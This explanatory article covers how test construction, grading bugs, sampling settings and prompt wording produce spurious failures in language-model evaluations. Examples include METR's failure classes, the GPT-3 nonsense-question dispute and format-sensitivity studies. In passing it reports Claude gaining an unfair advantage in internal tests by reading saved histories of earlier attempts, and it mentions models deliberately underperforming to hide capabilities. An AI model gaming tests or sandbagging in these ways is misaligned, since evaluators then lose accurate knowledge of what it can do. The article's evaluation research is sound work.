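# How test construction and prompt framing produce spurious failures in large language model evaluation

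## What counts as a spurious failure?

A spurious failure is a failed result caused by the test, its setup or an easily corrected habit of the model, rather than by a missing capability. Tests of large language models, usually called benchmarks or evaluations, are sets of exam questions, puzzles or programming jobs, with software that marks the results. A model that has the ability being tested can still score low because the prompt is confusing, the answer key is wrong, or the marking software cannot read a correct reply.

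The difference matters because people act on these scores. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drafted a protocol in which a developer compares a model's score with fixed thresholds before deploying the model or building a stronger one. If a software bug pushes the score below a threshold, the developer passes a safety check it should have failed.

### How a model produces an answer

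A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and the temperature, $T$, sets how random the draw is. If there are only two tokens, with $z$ values of 2 and 1, the likelier one has a probability of 0.73 at $T = 1$ and 0.88 at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the software picks it every time. In METR's experience, success on a task can vary a lot between runs with the same agent and prompt, and this often happens even at a temperature of zero, which should give the same answer on every run. This variation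 alone makes one failed attempt weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may well write a second question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good replies, which produces an instruction-tuned model that answers the question. GPT-3 was a base model when OpenAI released it in 2020, while today's chatbots are instruction-tuned. A base model's most likely continuation can differ from the best answer. In the strongest cases, the model imitates someone who gets things wrong, although it could do better, as METR's founder Beth Barnes told Filan (2024) in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

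### One item on its way through a test

An item is one question or task, together with an answer key or a program that checks the result. For example, the item "A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils do 7 boxes hold?" has the key 84. The software that runs the test, called a harness, takes the item through several steps, and a model that can multiply 12 by 7 can still lose the mark at any of them.

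The item itself may be faulty. If somebody typed 94 into the key, every correct answer fails.

Next the harness builds a prompt around the item. It may add instructions, labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", or some solved examples, which make it a few-shot prompt. The prompt format is the layout of these parts (labels, spacing, separators, order), as distinct from the task itself. A bug here might cut off the last line, leaving the number of boxes out of the prompt. Barnes described a subtler problem to Filan, in which the tester uses a different format from the one developers trained the model on, and the model gets confused and looks much less able than it is.

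The model then writes its output, usually under a length limit. A model that works through the multiplication in small steps can hit the limit before it reaches 84.

The next step is answer extraction, in which a program picks the final answer out of the text. If the program takes the last number it finds, and the model wrote "84, because each of the 7 boxes holds 12," it extracts 12 instead of 84.

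The grader then compares the answer with the key. A program that compares characters will reject "eighty-four" when the key is "84". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar failure on a real test, where a grader marked "96.12" wrong because the key was "96.124991…".

Finally, the harness averages the marks. If the model's server timed out and the harness scored the empty reply as zero, the average includes a failure on a question the model never answered. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at API providers, the companies whose servers testers use to reach a model, as the biggest source of evaluation errors, with newer models affected most.

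Many tests replace the free-form answer with a forced choice, where the model must pick one of a fixed set of options, typically A to D. This makes marking easier but creates other problems. Two testers can also use the same items but run them differently. The Decoder reported that when Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it found discrepancies in all of them, including different prompt wordings and temperatures.

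### Capability and behaviour

Behaviour is what a model does in response to a particular prompt and setting, while capability is what it can do under some reasonable way of asking. A test records only behaviour, and the tester infers capability from it. Linguists have long made a similar distinction between performance and competence, since a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar of the language. A model that succeeds reliably under one setup very probably has the capability, provided that it did not cheat or guess. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may succeed under a different setup. Elicitation is the work of finding prompts, tools and settings under which a model shows what it can do.

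CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of published scientific papers, shows how much results can change while the model stays the same. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, from a group at Princeton, lists scores for the Anthropic model of 33.33% with one scaffold and 42.22% with another. An Anthropic researcher then found over-strict grading, ambiguous instructions, and tasks with random elements that nobody could reproduce exactly. Anthropic reported a score of 95% with those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic has an interest in that number, but the Princeton group's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, confirms that the new scaffold did drastically better, especially after manual correction of grading errors, and now declares the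 benchmark solved.

The definition of capability depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable." A prompt that contains the answer doesn't show that the model has the capability, and Filan suggested to Barnes that whoever finds the one magic prompt may have done the thinking for the model. Barnes conceded that the idea of having a capability is fuzzy. Her working rule was that a prompt that helps on a wide range of tasks is fair, since anyone could put it in front of every task, but a hint tailored to a single task needs care.

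Some researchers want a stricter definition of capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items, so neither a single output nor the name of a benchmark can establish whether a model has it. A model that solves a problem under one phrasing in twenty has the capability in the permissive sense but hardly has it in the strict one. Assessing what a determined attacker could get out of a model requires the permissive sense, while deciding whether to rely on it to run a payroll requires the strict one.

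Tasks also mix abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that searches a three-dimensional space for a reward. The agent has to understand that the reward still exists when something hides it, and it also has to steer. If the tester wants to measure the understanding of hidden objects, steering is an auxiliary task demand, meaning something the test requires besides the ability in question. The paper also shows that systems with similar overall scores can differ widely in their underlying abilities. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

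### METR's three classes of failure

Alongside its protocol, METR published guidelines for elicitation that sort an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Class | Criteria | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Has no relation to the underlying capability; a bug-fix, a little training data or a small change to the scaffold removes it; the same fix works on nearly all other tasks | The agent's code accidentally cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds |
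| Real failure | No obvious fix exists, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in its context |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for any one task, but perhaps none that works well across all tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own repair |

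Whether METR considers a failure spurious depends largely on how general the fix is. A model that does not know today's date fails spuriously, because one line added to every prompt fixes the problem. A model that lacks a key fact about one task has a real failure, because supplying that fact would amount to a hint. METR also considers whether the errors run in one direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, METR treats this as a correctable habit, but if its estimates of how many tokens a plan will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR counts the failure as real. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious habit.

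A "real" failure in METR's sense does not prove that the model lacks the capability, because the category includes cases in which a better scaffold would help but would take a lot of work to find or build. METR counts refusals as spurious because light training would probably remove them, and it worries about people who steal a model and retrain it. For a customer who wants to know how the product will behave, however, a refusal is a valid result.

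METR presents the scheme as an informed guess based on its staff's experience of testing models. It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, or confirmed by experiment that the classes are natural clusters or behave as described. Misclassified failures can distort the results because METR's procedure lets testers fix spurious failures or count them as successes. As METR notes, treating a spurious failure as real makes the model look weaker than it is, while the opposite mistake makes it look stronger. Deliberate underperformance, in which a model does badly on a test to hide what it can do, is a separate problem.

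### A formula for the observed score

Let $c$ be the share of items that the model can solve, $m$ the share of its correct answers that the test loses, and $g$ the share of failures that the test wrongly credits. Then

$$\text{observed score} = c(1-m) + (1-c)g$$

The first term is the share of items that the model can solve and that are marked correct, and the second is the share that it can't solve but that are marked correct anyway. With $c = 0.80$, $m = 0.15$ and $g = 0.05$, the first term is 0.68 and the second is 0.01, so a model that can solve 80% of the items scores 69%.

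The same relation has been used for decades to correct counts from imperfect medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, credit the correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and apply it to tests in which one language model marks another's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also uses it. In both papers, $c$ is the share of answers that are actually correct, and the only errors included are the judge's. Here, $m$ includes losses at every step from the item to the average.

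Working backwards from a score is where the trouble starts. Hold $g$ at 0.05, and all of these pairs give 0.69:

| Share the model can solve ($c$) | Share of correct answers lost ($m$) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

From the 69% score alone, a reader cannot tell whether the model failed nearly a third of the items or answered them all correctly on a test that lost nearly a third of its answers.

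The observed score is too low when $c$ is greater than $g/(m+g)$, which is 0.25 in the worked example, and too high when $c$ is smaller. Lee and colleagues give a threshold of 0.75 for a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. These errors also shrink the gaps between models. With $m = 0.15$ and $g = 0.05$, models that can solve 80% and 90% of the items score 69% and 77%. This assumes that the test wrongly rejects the same share of both models' correct answers, which is often false. If a second model can solve only 75% of the items but its answers happen to suit the harness, so that $m$ is 0.02, it scores about 75% and overtakes the model that can solve 80%.

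The term $g$ stands for spurious success, the opposite of spurious failure. Blind guessing among four options gives $g = 0.25$. A model can also take a shortcut, such as judging that a conclusion follows from a text whenever the two share enough words, or it may have seen the test's answers during training. Answers can also leak during the test. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the saved history of earlier attempts. Spurious failures and spurious successes can occur in the same test and partly cancel, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the test is sound.

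Given $m$ and $g$, the corrected value is $c = (\text{score} - g) / (1 - m - g)$. In the worked example, this is 0.64 divided by 0.80, which gives the original 0.80. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers. For the judge just described and a raw score of 0.3, they need about 200 marked answers to estimate the true share to within an interval less than 0.1 wide. Human markers can catch losses at extraction and comparison this way because the correct answer is in the text. When the prompt was at fault, the model usually wrote a wrong answer, and the markers will rightly mark it wrong. Finding that loss requires running the item again with a different prompt.

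## Did GPT-3 fail the nonsense questions, or did the prompts?

In 2020 OpenAI gave a limited number of outsiders early access to GPT-3, and some of them tested it by asking it questions. It answered many ordinary questions well, but it answered nonsensical ones just as confidently, and for the next two years people argued about why. Critics took these answers as a sign that GPT-3 had no understanding of what it was saying, while its defenders blamed the prompts.

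### The default prompt and "yo be real"

For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker tested the model with the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested. The prompt consisted of five solved examples. Each asked for a plain fact, such as US life expectancy or the winner of the 1995 World Series, and had a direct answer.

With that prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes. It also answered that Lacker's foot has two eyes, and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. It said that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and when Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did. It named William Penn as US president in 1700 and James I as president in 1620. Lacker thought these were good guesses in a sense, since both men had been in charge of something connected with the future United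 States.

GPT-3 was still a base model, and every question in the document Lacker gave it to continue gets a straight answer. A straight answer is therefore the most likely continuation, even when the question is absurd. Lacker himself noted that the prompt contained no nonsense questions and that different prompts can change GPT-3's behaviour drastically.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that GPT-3 was completing the conversation as the AI in it would, whether or not the answers were right. He added an introduction to Lacker's prompt describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. He then added two example nonsense questions with that reply. With these changes, GPT-3 began giving the same reply to new nonsense questions.

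Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and may have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea further in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He wrote a longer prompt in which about a third of the solved examples were nonsense questions. He set the temperature to zero, and he removed each question before asking the next so earlier replies could not influence later ones.

| Kind of question | Correctly classified by GPT-3 |
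|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible questions about physically impossible things | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions that nobody could answer | 5 of 10 |
| **All sensible questions** | **29 of 36** |
| **Nonsense questions** | **14 of 15** |

The only nonsense question GPT-3 failed to catch was how to calculate the volume of a square, which many people would also accept. It caught the question of how many eyes a foot has but accepted the same question about a chicken. Only the noun differs, so GPT-3 cannot have been reacting to the form of the sentence.

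Sabeti scored the sensible questions a little generously. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and he noticed that both "How" questions in his prompt were nonsense. After he added two sensible ones, GPT-3 gave a good answer, and he counted the item as a success. Without that change to the prompt, the total is 28.

He also rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense examples as eight sensible questions, and left the results out of the totals. GPT-3 rejected six of them. The prompt had marked "How do you sporkle a morgle?" as nonsense, and GPT-3 called "How do you spackle a wall?" nonsense too. It also rejected every question he tried about rainbows in Hawaii. He left out five other sensible questions, about animals and shapes, all of which GPT-3 accepted. Including all thirteen brings the figure for sensible questions to 36 of 49, or 73%.

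Classifying a question as sensible is also different from answering it correctly. GPT-3 got four of the six questions about physically impossible things wrong, answering that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. The introduction gave GPT-3 a way to object to nonsense, but these questions weren't nonsense, and it could have answered "no" under any of the prompts.

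### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

In August 2020, the psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a harsher assessment, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review. They gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories that require everyday knowledge to continue. In the best-known story, you add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice, can't smell anything because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

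OpenAI had not given Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis access to GPT-3 despite repeated requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 tests with the prompt, settings, output and their verdict for each. They judged 71 continuations to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. According to Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, the tests came from only about 80 distinct examples, because Summers-Stay ran almost every example twice, once at a temperature of zero and once at his preferred settings, with a temperature of 0.7.

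The two runs often disagreed. In one story, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 put the birth in Barcelona at a temperature of zero and in Tokyo at the other settings. In another, a host has to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. At a temperature of zero, the host cuts the door in half with a table saw. At the other settings, the host takes the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. Whether GPT-3 appeared to understand how to move the table therefore depended on the run.

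Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the tests to be hard and had tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every test to which the game responded reasonably and kept no record of those tests. GPT-3's 45% success rate therefore covers only tests that the game had already failed. That figure would be fairly close to the rate for all their stories if they wrote 100 and the game handled 20, but far from it if they wrote 1,000 and the game handled 920.

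One blogger pointed out that if the game and GPT-3 had been identical, the filter would have left only failures on the list. The successes come from differences between the two systems and from the randomness in their outputs. The blogger also objected to the marking. In one test, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold soup with eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody in a restaurant does that. But the story was already strange, since nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses, and it is reasonable for a model that continues text to continue a strange story strangely. In a run of the grape juice story, the drinker stops because of the look on a brother's face. Marcus and Davis also marked this as a failure, saying the brother had no reason to look concerned, although the next paragraph could easily have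 supplied one.

These are strong objections to some of the verdicts, but genre is harder to use as an excuse for the answers about the door, the table saw and sudden death from grape juice. The blogger could make the case only because Marcus and Davis had published every output with its settings, including runs with typing errors in the prompt. Readers can therefore reject the verdicts that look unfair and keep the rest. The discarded tests are still missing, so nobody can work out a failure rate from the list.

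Marcus and Davis also expected the reply that a better prompt would help, and gave an example. In their reworded grape juice prompt, they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offered two options. GPT-3 picked "This is a safe mixture." They answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a serious problem for a user who doesn't already know whether the drink is safe, because the two prompts produce opposite answers and the user can't tell from the output which to believe. The correct answer is also weak evidence that the better prompt helped, because random guessing between two options would be right half the time.

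### Hofstadter repeats the charge

The nonsense questions came up again in June 2022, when The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay by the cognitive scientist. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and it replied October 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it replied toast and fruit. The essay prints nine such exchanges but gives no settings or introductory prompt.

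Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought it had no concepts, only a huge amount of absorbed text, and babbled when a question fell outside that text. In his view, most people missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were in publicly available text.

The defence was the same as in 2020. A poster called rictic told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that actually happened. He tossed a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, and reported that GPT-3 told them apart reliably in his first and only attempt. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reported a similar comparison in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022). When the prompt described a highly intelligent question-answering bot, GPT-3 confidently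 answered questions about walking across the English Channel and moving the Golden Gate Bridge. When the prompt also said that the bot replies "Nonsense" to nonsense, GPT-3 rejected both questions and still gave the right city for the 1992 Olympics. Sejnowski concluded that Hofstadter's comment may have revealed more about Hofstadter's naive prompting than about the model.

The question about the record time for walking across the Channel is not obviously absurd, because in 2015 a Sudanese refugee walked almost the whole way through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. The exchanges also appear to come from a single session. If so, each invented answer stayed in the text that GPT-3 was continuing, and by the fifth question it had four of them to imitate, a problem that Sabeti's procedure avoided.

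The model also changed between the two rounds. Lacker tested the base model of 2020, while rictic used text-davinci-002, a later, instruction-tuned version. Critics noticed old failures were disappearing. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) discusses the question of whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. GPT-3 once replied that there was nothing to worry about, but later gave sensible answers. A good reply in 2022 is therefore poor evidence of what the 2020 model could have done with a better prompt. Cammarata's and Sabeti's results don't have this problem, because they came from the same period as Lacker's.

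### Davis's check with three replies

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would reject sensible questions if they were odd enough. He also thought rictic's prompt was flawed, because in everyday speech "yo be real" is a fair response both to a meaningless question and to one you couldn't possibly answer. So he wrote a prompt that allowed three replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He gave an example of each and reported every question he ran with that prompt.

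GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. The question is unusual but clear, and the answer is no, since there are nine muses and eight planets. It gave the same reply when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It gave a real answer to seven questions and got five of them right. In one of the two errors, it dated a solar eclipse visible from Buffalo to April 7, 2024, one day early.

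From a very small sample, Davis concluded that GPT-3 was probably better than chance at telling the three categories apart, but certainly not reliable. His results fit Sabeti's, in which the sensible questions most likely to be labelled nonsense were those that resembled the nonsense examples. Similarly, when Sejnowski told GPT-3 to explain why a question was nonsense or had no clear answer, it called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants come in a variety of sizes.

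The "I don't know" replies are harder to interpret. A model that had the relevant knowledge might still use a reply the prompt offered, and Davis's example of when to use it (the name of Lincoln's barber) did little to show how confident the model should be before answering. The reply to the Homer question is the most informative, since anyone who knows roughly when Homer and Lincoln lived can answer it. But when Davis ran some of the same questions with rictic's prompt, which did not suggest "I don't know", GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know". So for those questions, the extra option had not displaced correct answers.

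Davis (2022) looked at another side of framing in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, a collection he describes as somewhat cherry-picked for failure. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that the earliest date was nine months away, after the birth of a new cow. In another version, Davis specified that he meant literally alive, eating grass and giving milk, and GPT-3's answer ended with a resurrection on Judgment Day. When he asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 answered that she never would. "When" presupposes that the cow will come back, and GPT-3 mostly answered as if that were true. It could give the right answer once the question dropped that presupposition.

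The last item in the collection, from October 2022, has the opposite problem. Davis told GPT-3 to notice illogical questions and then asked for advice about growing delphiniums. GPT-3 called the request illogical on the grounds that the request assumed a person having trouble with delphiniums was an expert on them.

### The argument over sampling settings

A commenter on rictic's post concluded, much as Davis did, that GPT-3 looked more like a very sophisticated lookup system than something with a model of the world. With a similar prompt, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, which is obscure but meaningful. It also answered a flat "No" when asked whether Galileo ever visited San Marino, though the commenter thought the evidence couldn't rule out a visit.

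Another commenter blamed the settings. The first run had used the defaults, including a temperature of 0.7, and repeated attempts at the Harding question with those settings gave several different answers, some with names. This commenter then used a "best of 20" setting, which generates 20 complete replies and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. GPT-3 now replied that there was no record of Galileo visiting San Marino and gave similarly careful replies to four other questions.

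Sabeti's figures show how much the temperature setting can matter. For the question "How many bonks are in a quoit?", GPT-3 gave a 36% probability to "yo", the first token of "yo be real". The next most likely token, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. The software therefore picks "yo" every time at temperature 0, but in only about 36% of runs at temperature 1.

Better sampling didn't fix everything. In the best-of-20 run, GPT-3 dismissed the question of whether ten elephants can fit in a Tesla as nonsense, though it had correctly answered "No" with the default settings. It also repeated its earlier claim that ginkgo cells have 40 chromosomes, when they have 24. The rerun's prompt also contained a different earlier answer, so the settings were not the only difference between the runs.

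### How the new prompt makes the task easier

A third commenter defended Hofstadter by arguing that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model trained on such text should initially assign a very high probability to the next question being sensible. Stating in the prompt that some questions will be nonsense greatly lowers that probability.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write $N$ for "the question is nonsense", $S$ for "the question is sensible" and $q$ for the words of the question. Then

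$$\frac{P(N \mid q)}{P(S \mid q)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(q \mid N)}{P(q \mid S)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of nonsense before reading the question. The second is the strength of the evidence in the question, meaning how much more likely these words are in a nonsense question than in a sensible one.

Suppose the model objects only when it is at least 80% sure that a question is nonsense, or odds of 4 to 1. The commenter guessed that about 1 question in 10,000 is nonsense when the prompt gives no warning, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. To reach 4 to 1, the evidence has to favor nonsense by 4 × 9,999 to 1, or about 40,000 to 1. With a warning, the commenter guessed 1 in 3, so the starting odds are 1 to 2 and evidence of 8 to 1 is enough. The model can therefore object on evidence about 5,000 times weaker when it has been warned.

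Evidence of 8 to 1 is easy to find. Suppose that mixing words from unrelated subjects, such as "Obama" and "prime number", is 10 times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. After the warning, this clue raises the probability of nonsense from 33% to 83%, and the model rejects the question. Without the warning, the probability rises only from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the model answers. Someone who knows what Egypt and bridges are has far stronger evidence and doesn't need the warning. The commenter compared the model to a weak student taking an exam in an unfamiliar subject, who rarely concludes that a question is a trick because all the questions look strange.

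The figures of 1 in 10,000 and 80% are guesses. The 1 in 3 figure is close to the share of nonsense among the examples in Sabeti's prompt, and rictic's coin made that share 1 in 2. The new prompt both allows GPT-3 to object and indicates that nonsense is common. The first change only corrects the framing, but the second does more than that. If GPT-3 succeeds with the new prompt, we cannot tell which change made the difference.

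The argument also assumes that GPT-3 would have objected under the old prompt if it had assigned a high enough probability to the question being nonsense. That is doubtful, because all five examples in Lacker's prompt get a direct answer. A model could assign a high probability to a question being nonsense and still predict that the AI in this document will answer it. The commenter replied that predicting text includes predicting whether a person would call the question nonsense. That is a fair point about text in general, but it is weaker for a document with a fixed pattern. A prompt that allowed objections while making clear that nonsense is very rare would have separated the two effects, but nobody in the dispute tried one.

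Sabeti's counts give an idea of how GPT-3 would have performed if nonsense questions were as rare as the commenter supposed. It rejected 7 of his 36 sensible questions. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about 1,900 of 10,000 questions if only one were nonsense. The real number would probably be lower, because everyday questions are easier than many of Sabeti's. But even a 1% false rejection rate would mean rejecting about 100 sensible questions for each nonsense question caught.

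### What the two sides established

The defenders showed that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense to some degree, and that the default prompt hid this. Even allowing for the warning, a model that couldn't tell the difference would have scored far below Sabeti's 14 out of 15. Hofstadter therefore couldn't conclude from nine answers under one prompt that GPT-3 had no concepts at all, because it behaved differently under another reasonable prompt. Sabeti remarked that a tester can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but can't prove that it doesn't, and the writer Gwern Branwen made the same claim about language models in general.

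The critics showed that GPT-3's ability to recognize nonsense was unreliable. Davis and Sabeti independently found, using different prompts and different versions of the model, that it often confused unusual questions with meaningless ones. It also made mistakes about sensible questions, such as the one about the bulldozer in the breadbox, and these can't be blamed on a prompt that didn't allow it to object. Marcus and Davis were also right that a user had no way to tell which prompt to trust. These findings don't establish their larger claim that GPT-3 learned only correlations between words, because a model with a patchy understanding of the world could make the same errors.

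In METR's scheme, GPT-3's failure to object to nonsense questions is closer to a "tradeoff" than to a spurious failure. Placing one introduction before every question largely removes the failure, as would be expected if it were spurious, but it also made GPT-3 reject questions about rainbows and spackle that deserved an answer.

More training improved the answers in a way that the prompts had not. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, users reported that it handled Hofstadter's questions sensibly with no special introduction, though it still made things up elsewhere. Hofstadter's views had changed by June 2023, when he gave a podcast interview that *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts at length.

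## How much does prompt wording change a score?

The prompts in the GPT-3 dispute differed in substance, because one of them warned the model about nonsense and gave it a way to object. Prompts can also differ in ways that don't change the request. A tester has to choose how to label the question, what to put between the label and the text, how to number the answer options and how to phrase the instruction. In a few-shot prompt, the tester also chooses which solved examples to show and in what order. Even a choice as small as whether to put a colon after the label sometimes changes a language model's score.

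Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, illustrate this with one item in two formats:

| First format | Second format |
|---|---|
| Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs | Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs |
| Answers: | ANSWERS: |
| A. chickens | A. chickens |
| B. dogs | B. dogs |
| C. frogs | C. frogs |
| D. turtles | D. turtles |
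| Answer: | ANSWER: |

Only the capitals in the two labels differ. In their example, the model chose B with the first format and A with the second.

"Answer" and "ANSWER" reach the model as different tokens, so the probabilities it computes for the next token differ too. A small shift doesn't change the top choice when B has a probability of 80% and A has 10%, but it can put A ahead when B leads by 41% to 39%.

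### FormatSpread and the 76-point gap

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much prompt formatting changes a score. In FormatSpread, a format is a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The tool generates new formats by changing the capitals in the labels, the separators, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of options (A and B, 1 and 2, I and II), but it never changes the words of a label. It excludes layouts that people wouldn't write, and if the options change from A and B to I and II, it changes the instruction to match.

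For a set of formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

Sclar and colleagues measured it on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Of these, 19 were multiple-choice and 34 asked the model to classify a text. They kept the solved examples and their order fixed, so that only the format varied. The models were Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon 7B, and GPT-3.5. (The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

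With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The paper's best-known figure, 76 points, is the largest gap between two equivalent formats on a single task that the abstract reports for Llama 2 13B. It is about ten times the median, so it shows how large the effect can be but is a poor estimate for an ordinary test.

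Ten formats are a small sample, but running 320 formats on 1,000 examples takes 320,000 answers. FormatSpread avoids most of that work by using early results to decide which formats to test further. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy, draws one random value from each distribution, and runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples. It then updates that format's distribution with the results and repeats the process, so promising formats get more tests than poor ones. The tool uses half its answers to search for the best format this way and the other half to search for the worst. With 51,200 answers, its estimate of the spread came within 1 point of the true value, while dividing the same number of answers evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

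Sclar and colleagues used 320 prompt formats and 40,000 answers per task. The median spread in scores across formats was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2 points, respectively. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were still sensitive to format.

Format also affected comparisons between models. When the scores of Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, their order reversed by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. A tester can't avoid this by finding one format that works well for all models. When one format beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also did so on the 13B model only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

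### Varying everything at once

FormatSpread keeps the instruction and the solved examples fixed. *DOVE*, a 2025 dataset by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, varies five features together: the numbering of options, the separator between them, their order, the wording of the instruction, and whether the prompt includes five solved examples or none. This gives 6,552 versions of each question ($6 \times 7 \times 6 \times 13 \times 2$). *DOVE* covers 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and contains 250 million answers from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

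The accuracy of one model, OLMo, on the commonsense test HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%. This range may partly reflect answer order, because one of the six orderings always puts the correct option first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% with it. Wording alone had a much smaller effect. When Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other features, changing the instruction moved Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8 points.

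Including solved examples in the prompt made scores vary less, but the gap between the best and worst prompt still exceeded 20 points on every dataset plotted. The model got some questions consistently right or consistently wrong across all versions of the prompt.

### Newer models and attempted remedies

Most of these results come from old or small models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated the format test on 52 tasks with eight small open models, then ran ten of those tasks on two much larger models from spring 2025. The table gives the average spread on those ten tasks.

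| Model | Median accuracy, averaged over tasks | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

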